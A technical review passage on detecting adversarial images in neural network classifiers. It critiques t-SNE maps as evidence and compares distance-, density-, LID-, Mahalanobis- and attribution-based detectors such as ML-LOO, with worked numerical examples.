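t-SNE limits how remote a point can look, so even if adversarial images lie far outside the region that clean images occupy, they may not appear far away on the map. Bergam and colleagues measure a point's remoteness as the width of the widest empty strip that separates it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). On a finished map of many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the point is in the original data. In their experiments, it seldom exceeded 0.2.

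The way t-SNE defines neighbours limits how far out a point can sit on the map. Even a very remote point has neighbour probabilities that add up to 1, so it always keeps some minimum attraction to the other points. On the map, similarity falls with actual distance, so a point placed too far out is less similar to the others than it is in the feature space, and the optimisation pulls it back in.

Bergam and colleagues show the practical effect on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, each with 30 features. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept them mostly apart. All 50 counted as outliers by the strip measure, but this only means that some strip, however narrow, separated each of them from the ordinary transactions. That is a weak condition in 30 dimensions, and many ordinary transactions may meet it too. Comparing the two plots is more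 informative because both used the same data.

In their further tests, t-SNE often placed outliers at the edge of a cluster. The maps by Valentim and colleagues show a similar pattern at the layer of DENSER's network where attacked images began to separate from their originals. There, the separated attacked points seemed to encircle the clean ones. Such a ring could form whether the attacked points were just outside the clean region or very far from it.

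### Reading maps of adversarial features

A visible gap between clean and attacked images thus does not measure how far apart their features are, though some papers treat it as if it did. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) compares its attack with two others on t-SNE maps of a DenseNet-121 network. It treats a greater distance between clean and attacked images as a sign of a better attack, and a clear separation on the map as further support for its own method. But t-SNE could produce the same gap from features that differ much less. The share of images that the network misclassifies measures the strength of the attack directly.

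*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports a possible case of exaggerated clustering in practice. It applies UMAP, a mapping method closely related to t-SNE, to the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. UMAP made the activations look more tightly clustered, but the clusters did not correspond to meaningful differences between radio channels.

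A map that shows no gap between clean and adversarial images is equally hard to interpret. The closest published test used unfamiliar images instead of attacked ones. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) mapped a CIFAR-10-trained ResNet-18's features for CIFAR-10 test images together with photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. Some of the textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks or automobiles. In the feature space, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so their membership was much less certain than the map suggested. An adversarial image could land inside a clean cluster in the same way and still have unusual features. Wang and colleagues' detector, for example, found signs of attack that their t-SNE maps did not show.

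Distances on the map are also a weak basis for a detection threshold. Liu and colleagues generated 500 points from two overlapping clusters, fixed the map, and calculated where an added point would land as they moved it in a straight line between the cluster centres. Its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way. A threshold on map position would treat those two nearly identical inputs very differently, while much larger movements elsewhere might barely change the map position.

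They used this instability as a diagnostic by measuring how far a point moves on the map after a moderate change to its features. For the three clusters they examined, the diagnostic picked out the misplaced textures with an average AUC of 0.75. This makes it a useful warning about individual points but only a modest detector.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2019) nevertheless builds a detector on t-SNE coordinates, with a separate map for each class and a second stage that combines the results from several layers. According to the paper, t-SNE has to receive adversarial images as well as natural ones to capture the slight changes that attacks make. The map therefore depends on the attacks used to build it, and good separation on those attacks is weak evidence that it will separate new ones. Valentim and colleagues' overlap score is less affected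 by arbitrary scaling because it compares two distances on the same map, but t-SNE may distort those distances by different amounts.

### Why insensitivity to distance can help

Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, argue that the property that makes weak clusters look strong also explains why t-SNE and its relatives outperform methods that try to preserve distances. In many dimensions, all distances tend to become similar, so a method that reproduces them shows little contrast.

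If every feature of every image receives independent random noise of the same strength, the noise adds nearly the same amount to all squared distances. With 768 features and Gaussian noise, this amount typically varies by only about 5% from pair to pair. t-SNE removes the common part, so it can recover groups that the noise had hidden. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. In one of their experiments, they raised the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000, and the map of two clusters looked much the same throughout, even as the distances in the data became almost uniform. The map correctly shows two groups but not how small the gap between them is compared with their spread, so whether to call it exaggerated depends on what the reader wants to know.

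The proofs also show only that such cases are possible, not how common they are. A dataset that produces exactly the same map, but with a constant added to all squared distances, needs one dimension fewer than there are points. For 10,000 images, that is 9,999 dimensions, far more than the 768 in a typical feature vector. Many researchers also reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, so the invariance is no longer exact, although Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from datasets with very different silhouette scores. These theorems therefore don't prove that any particular published gap between clean and adversarial images is an illusion.

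In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and 19 other specialists (2025) defend such maps as tools for exploration, comparable to a microscope. A map can reveal duplicated samples, wrong labels or an unexpected group. They advise against using it to support definitive statements about the data or running further computations on its two coordinates.

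### Checking a t-SNE plot

The easiest check is to repeat the map with several random seeds and perplexities. Clusters that appear in some maps but not others are probably products of the settings. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a perplexity of 5 split two overlapping clusters into many small pieces that disappeared at higher values. They recommend raising the perplexity at least until such pieces largely disappear, but not much further, because very high values can merge real clusters. The starting positions also affect the map. *Statistical embedding* (2021) cites experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which t-SNE preserved the large-scale arrangement much better when it started from a PCA plot than from random positions.

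Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it may seem. *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024) compared several mapping methods on collections of texts and found that t-SNE reproduced local neighbourhoods most consistently across seeds. Stable neighbourhoods are therefore normal for t-SNE. More importantly, for any given seed and perplexity, the four-point example gives the same map before and after 99 is added, so repeated runs can't reveal the difference.

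A PCA plot of the same features can reveal it. PCA is a linear projection that never places two points farther apart on the plot than they are in the feature space. For the original four points, the centres of the two pairs are about 2.9 times as far apart as the points within a pair. After the addition, the ratio is about 0.8. However, PCA's first two components can miss a real difference. In one genetic dataset in de Bodt and colleagues' review, the first two components accounted for only 5.8% of the variance. If an attack changes features in directions that vary little among clean images, the change may show up only in later components, so a researcher should report the share of variance and inspect more than two components.

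The most direct way to check a claim based on a t-SNE map is to compute the statistic behind it in the original feature space. For instance, a researcher can apply Valentim and colleagues' overlap criterion to distances between the feature vectors. If the silhouette score for the labels "clean" and "adversarial" is 0.8 on the map but 0.05 in the features, most of the visible gap comes from t-SNE. A claim about detecting adversarial images still needs a separate test on individual new images.

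## Measurements of distance within and between classes

Distances between the feature vectors themselves are free of the distortions of a t-SNE map. Researchers usually summarise them in two averages. The intra-class distance of class a is the average distance between two images of that class. The inter-class distance of classes a and b is the average distance between an image of one and an image of the other. If fᵢ is the feature vector of image i, and the classes contain n(a) and n(b) images, then

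D_intra(a) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖ / (n(a)·(n(a) − 1)),  with i and j both in a

D_inter(a, b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖ / (n(a)·n(b)),  with i in a and j in b

ratio = (average D_inter over all pairs of classes) / (average D_intra over all classes)

A high ratio means compact classes that lie far apart. The silhouette score compares the same two kinds of distance, but point by point.

The ratio of between-class to within-class distance is comparable across papers only if they used the same formula. Some studies measure from class centres (the average feature vector of each class) or use angles instead of straight-line distances, which changes the ratio. Take two classes in a plane with centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0), each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. Two images of the same class are about 1.8 apart on average and two images of different classes about 10.1, so the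 ratio is 5.7. If distances are measured from the centres instead, the classes are 10 apart, an image is about 1.25 from its own centre on average, and the ratio is 8.

### Whole datasets and single images

The ratio can show whether an attack disrupts the class structure of a whole dataset, but a detector has to determine whether a single image lies unusually far from the class the model assigns to it. Either can be true without the other.

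If an attack moves half the images of each class into the middle of the other class, two images with the same true label are on average as far apart as two with different labels, so the ratio falls from 5.7 to 1. But no distance can be used to detect the attacked images, because they lie exactly where clean images of their assigned class lie. If the attack instead swaps the two classes and also moves every image by 4 in the second direction, the model misclassifies every image and the ratio stays at 5.7. These attacked images are easy to detect, because each typically lies four standard deviations from the clean images of its assigned class.

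### Class separation and robustness in eight networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) examined whether networks with better-separated classes are harder to attack. They compared eight ResNet-50 networks pretrained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. One was trained with labels. The other seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned features without labels, for instance by learning to produce similar features for two altered views of the same picture. The researchers adapted each network to CIFAR-10 in two ways, by training only a linear classifier on top of the frozen network and by fine-tuning all its weights. They then measured distances within and between classes, using the networks' 2,048-dimensional feature vectors.

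These distances showed no meaningful correlation with robustness in either setting. The networks' robustness ranking also changed after fine-tuning. Under a mild FGSM attack, the frozen version of SwAV, one of the self-supervised networks, lost 79% of its accuracy, and the frozen supervised network lost 53%. After fine-tuning, SwAV lost 17% and the supervised network lost 35%.

Another measurement did better, at least for frozen networks. Çağatan and colleagues compared the attack's effect on the logits with its effect on the features, using one ratio for the change in direction and another for the size of the change. Together, the two ratios explained 56–85% of the variation in accuracy loss among frozen networks, depending on the dataset, but only 5–52% after fine-tuning. These ratios have the advantage of including the effect of the attack, whereas distances between clean images don't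 show how far a small change to the pixels will move an image. However, neither result is firm with only eight networks. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and two irrelevant predictors would explain 29% of the variation on average by chance.

### Where an attacked image can land

The example of two classes in the plane also applies to detection. The model assigns every point with a first coordinate above 5 to the second class, whose centre is (10, 0). An attacker moves an image of the first class across this boundary. A detector flags any image that lies more than 3.03 standard deviations from the centre of its assigned class. 1% of clean images exceed this threshold.

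| The attacked image lands at | Distance from (10, 0) | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 4 | flags it |
| (9.5, 0) | 0.5 | misses it |
| (9.5, 4) | 4.03 | flags it only if it measures the second direction |

An attack that minimizes the change to an image tends to stop just past the boundary, as at (6, 0). Continuing to (9.5, 0) makes the model more confident in its wrong answer and the image less suspicious.

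A simple distance becomes less sensitive as more directions are added, even though the third point would suggest measuring as many as possible. Suppose there are 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack shifts one of them by 4. Small deviations across all the features add up, so a clean image typically lies 27.7 from its class centre and the attacked image about 28.0. At a 1% false positive rate, the distance would catch only about 3% of these attacks, while a detector that measured only the shifted feature would catch over 90%.

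In *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Rezaei (2026) used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that a layer's weights amplify least, then summed an image's squared activations along only those directions. This "tail energy" helped to detect the Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack. FAB, which searches for a minimal change, and Square, which tries random changes without using gradients, were harder to detect because their scores overlapped more with those of clean images.

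### Kernel density

Real classes are rarely round clouds, so the distance to a centre can mislead. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, instead compare an image with all the training images of its assigned class. The network first predicts a class t. The detector then takes the image's feature vector f from the last hidden layer and adds up a bell curve for each training image of class t:

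K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖f − fᵢ‖² / σ²)

A low sum means that few images of the class lie nearby. With training images at 9, 10 and 11 on a line and σ = 1, the sum is 1.66 for a point at 9.5 and 0.0001 for a point at 6. If the bandwidth σ is too small, the sum drops in every gap between training images, and if it is too large, the sum barely differs between nearby and distant points.

Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through the steps of an iterative attack. The density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. Further steps therefore make an image look more typical of the wrong class. Because density may fail when an adversarial image comes very close to the wrong class, they added a second score. They ran the network 50 times with random units switched off and measured how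 much its answers varied. Together, the two scores reached an AUC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, where the negative examples included both clean images and images with harmless random noise.

### Nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) checks a prediction against the labels of nearby training images. At each layer, the method finds the k training images nearest to the new one and counts how many have a label that disagrees with the prediction. It then compares the total across layers with the totals for a calibration set of clean images held back for this purpose. For example, 10 neighbours at each of three layers might give 8, 5 and 0 disagreements, a total of 13. If only 1% of calibration images have a total of 13 or more, the prediction has a credibility of 1%. Papernot and McDaniel also found low credibility for unfamiliar images that nobody had attacked,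 so a low value shows that the training data do not support the prediction, not necessarily that the image was attacked.

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, trained small networks to compress each layer's activations into a space where images of the same class lie close together, then counted disagreements among 10 neighbours in that space. They combined this detector with an adversarially trained classifier. On photographs of house numbers, the classifier alone got 22.59% of PGD images right. With the detector, the system either correctly classified or flagged 79.69% of them, and the detector's AUC was 0.906. The detector worked best on the first two layers, which Zizzo and colleagues attribute to adversarial images resembling the attacker's target class more in deeper layers.

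### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its own spread and allows for correlations between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the centre μ(c) of each class from the training images, then a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary around their class centres. The score of an image with feature vector f is

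M(x) = max over c of −(f − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ(c))

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre. If a class were centred at (10, 0) with a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the second direction, a point at (10, 0.4) would lie 0.4 from the centre in a straight line but 4 by Mahalanobis distance. A small shift can therefore stand out if clean images hardly vary in that direction.

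The score assumes that every class forms a normal distribution of the same shape. Lee and colleagues argue for this by showing that such distributions lead to a classifier of the same form as softmax. Other distributions do too, so this shows only that the assumption is possible. They also cite a t-SNE map with ten clearly separated classes, which is weak support because t-SNE does not preserve the shape of a cluster. Better evidence is that assigning images to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own classifier.

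The full detector changes the image slightly to raise its score, computes the score at several layers, and combines the results with weights learned from validation images. With a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it flagged 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner images at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality, the strongest earlier method. A detector tuned only on FGSM also worked against three more complex attacks. But when attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false at this false positive rate.

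### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two images can have equally many neighbours at the same average distance and still differ in how those neighbours are arranged. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, on a plane it multiplies the number by 4, and in m dimensions by 2ᵐ. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define it through F(r), the share of the data within distance r of the image:

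LID = limit of r·F′(r) / F(r) as r approaches 0

They estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −1 / ((1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ))

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because the number of neighbours rises from zero to four over a small increase in radius. In an example by Ma and colleagues, a clean and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same average distance to 50 neighbours, but the estimate is 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

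They expected adversarial images to have high LID because an attack can change every pixel and push an image off the low-dimensional surface where natural images of its class lie. Its neighbours then come from several such surfaces. This argument is plausible but is not a proof. They estimated LID at every layer from batches of 100 images, using as few as 20 nearest neighbours, and trained a classifier on the estimates. The classifier generally outperformed earlier scores on five attacks and three datasets.

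The result depends heavily on how confidently the model misclassifies the image. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, κ, for the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed all others. Ma and colleagues used κ = 0. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised κ from 0 in four steps on CIFAR-10 in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They trained one detector for each of the five values and another on a mixture of all five.

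| κ | Attacks detected after training on the same κ | Attacks detected after training on all five values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% |

Higher confidence probably moves an image from a position like (6, 0) to one like (9.5, 0), where its neighbours are arranged much like those of a clean image, which would explain the second column. The third column surprised Lu and colleagues, because the mixture contained five times as many adversarial images. The detector probably became worse at detecting images with unusual estimates because it had to find one rule that also covered images with nearly normal ones. The type of attack also mattered. EAD, which tends to concentrate its changes in a few pixels, escaped detection in 57% of cases even at κ = 0 with a detector trained on it. Lu and colleagues give no false positive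 rates for these figures.

On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught only 1–23% of adversarial images made on a different network. This is less serious than it looks, because the target network still classified at least 69% of those images correctly. The results for handwritten digits are more serious. At κ = 40, one version of EAD reduced the network's accuracy to under 2%, and the detector caught just 31% of the images.

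In *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, Lorenz reports better detection with multiLID, which gives the classifier a separate value for each neighbour instead of one average. LID, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance have become common baselines for detectors such as ML-LOO, which uses attribution scores.

### Comparison with one clean image

The scores so far need statistics from many training images. The detector in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (Mu, Li and colleagues, *Sensors*, 2025) compares each new image with just one. It picks a random training image with the same predicted label as the new image and joins the two images' activations from the last convolutional layer into one vector. A small network then decides whether both images are clean or one is adversarial. Mu and colleagues reason that an adversarial image keeps traces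 of its original class, so it should resemble the training image less than a clean image would.

The detector was trained on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and on versions attacked with BIM, an iterative form of FGSM, at a budget of 4/255. The tests used 10,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images, with four attacks at budgets of 4, 8 and 16. With ResNet-50, the detector's accuracy ranged from 97.04% to 99.80%. Its lowest accuracy across three other networks was 89.36%, for Inception V3 against AutoAttack at a budget of 4. The Mahalanobis detector reached only 71–75% in the ResNet-50 tests, far below its results on CIFAR-10.

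Mu and colleagues do not report false positive rates separately, but their figures set limits. Clean and adversarial images were equally numerous, so

accuracy = (1 − FPR + TPR) / 2

An accuracy of 99.80% requires a false positive rate of at most 0.4%. If every test used the same clean images, that limit holds for all the ResNet-50 results, and the detector must have caught about 94% of AutoAttack images at the smallest budget. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, at least 19% of alarms would then be correct. By the same reasoning, the Inception V3 detector had a false positive rate of at most 2.5% and missed about a fifth of the weakest AutoAttack images.

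The rate could be higher in practice. Mu and colleagues made their test pairs from images that the model classified correctly, but the supervised ResNet-50 in Çağatan and colleagues' study misclassified about 24% of clean ImageNet images. A clean image of a dog misclassified as a cat may also have features that match its partner poorly. The comparison's contribution is also uncertain, because the small network receives the new image's activations in full and could have learned to recognise altered activations without using the partner.

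### Following an image through the layers

An attacked image starts near its true class and ends near the wrong one, so its path through the network's layers may be unusual even if its final position is not. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues first searched for an image's nearest neighbours in a single layer and later recorded its distance to a reference point for each class at every layer. These distances tended to change differently across layers for adversarial images than for authentic ones. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies this idea to a network that recognises 500 people. Each face's distances to 500 reference points at 16 layers give 8,000 numbers, which go to a trained classifier.

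Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, reduce the route to one number. They compute the similarity s(c, l) between the image and the centre of class c at layer l, as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They then take a weighted sum over the layers for each class and keep the highest:

S = max over c of Σₗ w(l)·s(c, l)

Suppose a clean image of a cat has similarities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to the cat centre at four equally weighted layers, so its score is the average, 0.75. An adversarial image of a dog might have similarities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 to the dog centre, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 to the cat centre. At the last layer it is as close to the cat centre as the clean image is, but its average similarity is only 0.5 for dog and 0.575 for cat.

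Sun and colleagues flag images that score below 0.6855. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this caught 80.28% of Auto-PGD images on a ResNet-20. They present the method as needing no prior information about attacks, although they chose the threshold to separate clean scores from adversarial ones. They do not report the false positive rate, but another of their experiments gives a lower limit. In that experiment, a vote among middle layers replaced the network's answer only for flagged images, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.03% to 82.77%. The detector must therefore have flagged at least 9% of clean images. The same calculation gives at least 12% on a ResNet-18. At these rates, if one image in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than 1% of flagged images would be adversarial.

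Studies disagree about which layers are most informative. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) reports that the deepest layers separate clean and adversarial images best, and Ma and colleagues found that the difference in LID grew with depth. But Zizzo and colleagues got their best results from the first layers, and Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often beat the final one against DeepFool. These studies used different attacks, networks and scores, so no single layer is a safe choice.

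### The separability argument in FeatureLens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, apply the idea of distance to the picture itself. Their detector ignores the network's activations and computes 51 statistics of each image: 9 describe its frequency content, 39 its brightness gradients, 2 its edges and texture, and 1 its deviation from a set of normal images. They also offer a theorem on why this should work. Let φ(x) be the statistics of a clean image and φ(x′) those of its attacked version. If the distance between them exceeds the intra-class variation, the theorem states, a linear classifier puts x and x′ on opposite sides. The proof constructs one:

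w = φ(x′) − φ(x),  b = −w·φ(x) − ½‖w‖²

The rule w·φ + b gives −½‖w‖² for the clean image and +½‖w‖² for the attacked one, so it separates them. But a rule built this way would separate any two different points, and the proof never uses the condition about intra-class variation. The rule also depends on both versions of the image, so it can differ for every pair, while a detector needs one rule for all images.

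A counterexample needs only one statistic. Suppose its value lies between −0.1 and 0.1 for all clean images, and the attack moves some images to +1 and others to −1. Every shift is several times the spread of the clean images, and a linear rule can separate any one clean image from its adversarial version, but no single linear rule works for all of them. A rule that flags x when wx + b > 0 catches both +1 and −1 only if w + b and −w + b are both positive. Their sum, 2b, is then positive, so the rule also flags a clean image at 0. A nonlinear rule that flags everything beyond 0.5 in either direction would work. If "intra-class" refers to classes such as dogs and cats, even a nonlinear rule may fail, since a large shift can give an adversarial dog image the same statistics as a clean cat image. A valid theorem would need the shifts to share a direction in which they exceed the spread of all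 clean images.

When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy was at least 97.8% for FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. These results do not test the claim about linear separators, because all three classifiers that Yang and colleagues used (a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a small neural network and a set of decision trees) can draw nonlinear boundaries. Half of the test images were clean, so the best accuracy on FGSM, 99.75%, implies a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. Each standard split held only about 600 clean images, too few to measure much lower rates well.

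In transfer tests, the lowest accuracy was 86.17%, for the small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC there was still 0.992, so its scores ranked adversarial images above clean ones almost perfectly, but the threshold learned from Carlini-Wagner images was wrong for DAmageNet.

Harmless processing can also change image statistics. When Mu and colleagues added faint random noise to images before attacking them, the accuracy of ESRM, a detector based on statistics of neighbouring pixels, fell from 98% to 50%, no better than guessing. The accuracy of their own activation-based detector stayed above 97%. The main FeatureLens experiments do not include such a test.

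## Experiments that detect attacks from attribution maps

An attribution map scores how much each of an image's pixels or units contributes to the classifier's answer, whereas distances and densities compare the image's features with those of other images. If an attacker forces a wrong answer through pixels that would normally matter little, the contributions may form an unusual pattern even when the features look ordinary. Several groups have built detectors on this idea, and most report high detection rates, but they disagree about what the unusual pattern is.

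### Five attribution methods

Let f(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts. Gradient saliency gives pixel i the derivative of that score:

Sᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The derivative measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a comparison of attribution methods for security work, that the derivative can be small even for a pixel the network relies on heavily, because the output may have levelled off.

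Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline image u, often all black, to the image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(u + α(x − u)) dα

Here ∂ᵢf is the derivative with respect to pixel i. The scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(u).

Leave-one-out uses no derivatives. It sets one pixel at a time to a reference value, usually 0, and records how far the class score falls:

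φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎)

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with pixel i masked.

SHAP scores each pixel by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the pixel's average effect on the output when it is added to sets of other pixels. An exact calculation would need every possible set, so programs approximate it. One version does this by combining SHAP with Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score, then adds the maps up to give a coarse picture of the regions that affected the score.

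### Leave-one-out on a four-pixel image

For example, a model might distinguish cats from dogs in four-pixel images. Each pixel adds some amount to a total z, and the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). In a clean cat image the pixels add 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so z is 5 and the probability is 0.9933. Setting the first pixel to 0 removes its contribution of 2, which lowers the probability to 0.9526. The pixel's leave-one-out score is this drop, 0.0407.

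A weak attack lowers each contribution by 1.4, so z is −0.6 and the model answers "dog" with probability 0.6457. A strong attack lowers each contribution by 2.5, so z is −5. The interquartile range of the scores is their 75th percentile minus their 25th. For four scores, under the definition used below, this is the third-smallest score minus the smallest.

| Image | Answer | Leave-one-out scores | Interquartile range |
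|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | cat, 0.9933 | 0.0407, 0.0226, 0.0113, 0.0043 | 0.0183 |
| Weak attack | dog, 0.6457 | −0.1229, −0.0225, 0.0958, 0.2201 | 0.2187 |
| Strong attack | dog, 0.9933 | 0.0043, 0.0113, 0.0226, 0.0407 | 0.0183 |

The contributions to z are 0.5 apart in all three images. The scores spread out under the weak attack only because the probability curve is steep near the boundary between the classes and flat far from it. A threshold on the interquartile range would catch the weak attack but miss the strong one, which has exactly the same interquartile range as the clean image.

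### The spread of leave-one-out scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed this threshold as a detector in *ML-LOO*. They compared leave-one-out maps of CIFAR-10 images before and after a Carlini-Wagner attack, and found that the scores were more widely spread after the attack. Most attacked images had a greater spread than both their own originals and a clean image picked at random. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface, much as the weak attack did in the example. They also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from their median), but the interquartile range separated clean from attacked images slightly better.

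The spread at the output stops working when attacks vary in confidence, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their remedy is to compute leave-one-out scores for units inside the network as well. For a unit n whose activation is fₙ(x), the score of pixel i is

φₙ,ᵢ(x) = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎)

Units in the middle layers should show signs of uncertainty even when the final prediction has high confidence, because the features of an attacked image move away from those of the original only gradually from layer to layer. Each unit yields one measure of spread, and a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images combines these measures. Including the inner layers takes no extra runs of the network, since the same masked images serve for every unit. But each CIFAR-10 image still takes 3,072 runs, because it has 3,072 values and each is masked separately.

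Yang and colleagues tested six attacks, including two not covered so far. JSMA changes a small number of pixels, and the Boundary attack uses only the model's final decisions. For each attack, they altered 2,000 correctly classified test images. They trained the detectors on half of these and their clean originals, then tested them on the other 1,000 adversarial images and 1,000 clean ones. The table gives the AUC, followed by the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

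| Attack | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.990, 55% | 0.962, 57% | 0.995, 86% |
| PGD | 0.970, 52% | 0.958, 41% | 0.999, 96% |
| FGSM | 0.972, 29% | 0.770, 4% | 0.997, 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.990, 57% | 0.981, 60% | 0.994, 89% |
| Boundary | 0.990, 64% | 0.967, 60% | 0.997, 92% |
| JSMA | 0.986, 49% | 0.941, 45% | 0.981, 46% |

The AUCs are similar, but ML-LOO has a clear advantage at a 1% false positive rate, except against JSMA. That advantage depends on the network. On a 121-layer DenseNet, also with CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector caught more attacks than ML-LOO at the same false positive rate for four of the six attack types. It caught 48% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, and ML-LOO caught 33%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ML-LOO caught only 7% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on the DenseNet. If one image in a thousand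 were adversarial, about 92% of alarms would be false even at the 86% detection rate in the table.

The mixed-confidence experiment used the CIFAR-10 ResNet. For each Carlini-Wagner image, Yang and colleagues drew the confidence setting κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They trained all the detectors on this mixture and tested them on new mixed images, images with κ = 0 and images with κ = 50. They repeated the experiment with PGD, varying the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255.

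| Test images | Mahalanobis AUC | ML-LOO AUC | Attacks ML-LOO caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.641 | 0.711 | 12% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed | 0.640 | 0.840 | 25% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 0.966 | 0.988 | 87% |
| PGD, budget 0.005 | 0.578 | 0.767 | 9% |
| PGD, mixed | 0.813 | 0.953 | 60% |
| PGD, budget 0.03 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 89% |

ML-LOO was the best detector in every row, and the inner layers evidently help. But it still missed three quarters of the mixed Carlini-Wagner attacks at that false positive rate. It did worst on low-confidence attacks, which is more surprising because a wide spread of scores should expose them most easily. The pattern it learned from high-confidence attacks apparently does not fit low-confidence ones. Lu and colleagues had found a similar problem with local intrinsic dimensionality.

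ML-LOO transferred unevenly between attacks. After training on Carlini-Wagner images alone, it caught 82% of Boundary attacks and 72% of DeepFool attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but only 21% of PGD and 4% of FGSM attacks. Boundary and DeepFool, like Carlini-Wagner, try to keep the change to the image small, while PGD and FGSM change the image as much as a fixed limit allows. Yang and colleagues conclude from the AUCs that the method transfers to unknown attacks, but this is true only for attacks in the same family as the training attack. They did not test an adaptive attack.

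### Contributions of neurons to each class

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, attributed the classifier's output to neurons in its penultimate layer instead of to pixels. They computed a SHAP value for every neuron and every class, so an image's signature records how much each neuron raises or lowers each class's score. Their ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 has 64 of these neurons and ten classes, which gives a signature of 640 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to tell clean signatures from adversarial ones.

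Fidel and colleagues illustrate the idea with an image of a car that an attack made the classifier label as a cat. The signatures of clean cars shared five distinctive rows of neurons, and those of clean cats had a cluster of strong values elsewhere. The attacked image's signature kept two of the five car rows and gained part of the cat cluster. They speculate that the surviving rows correspond to features that small pixel changes cannot easily alter. If they are right, an attacked image's signature is a mixture of two classes, which a clean image would rarely produce.

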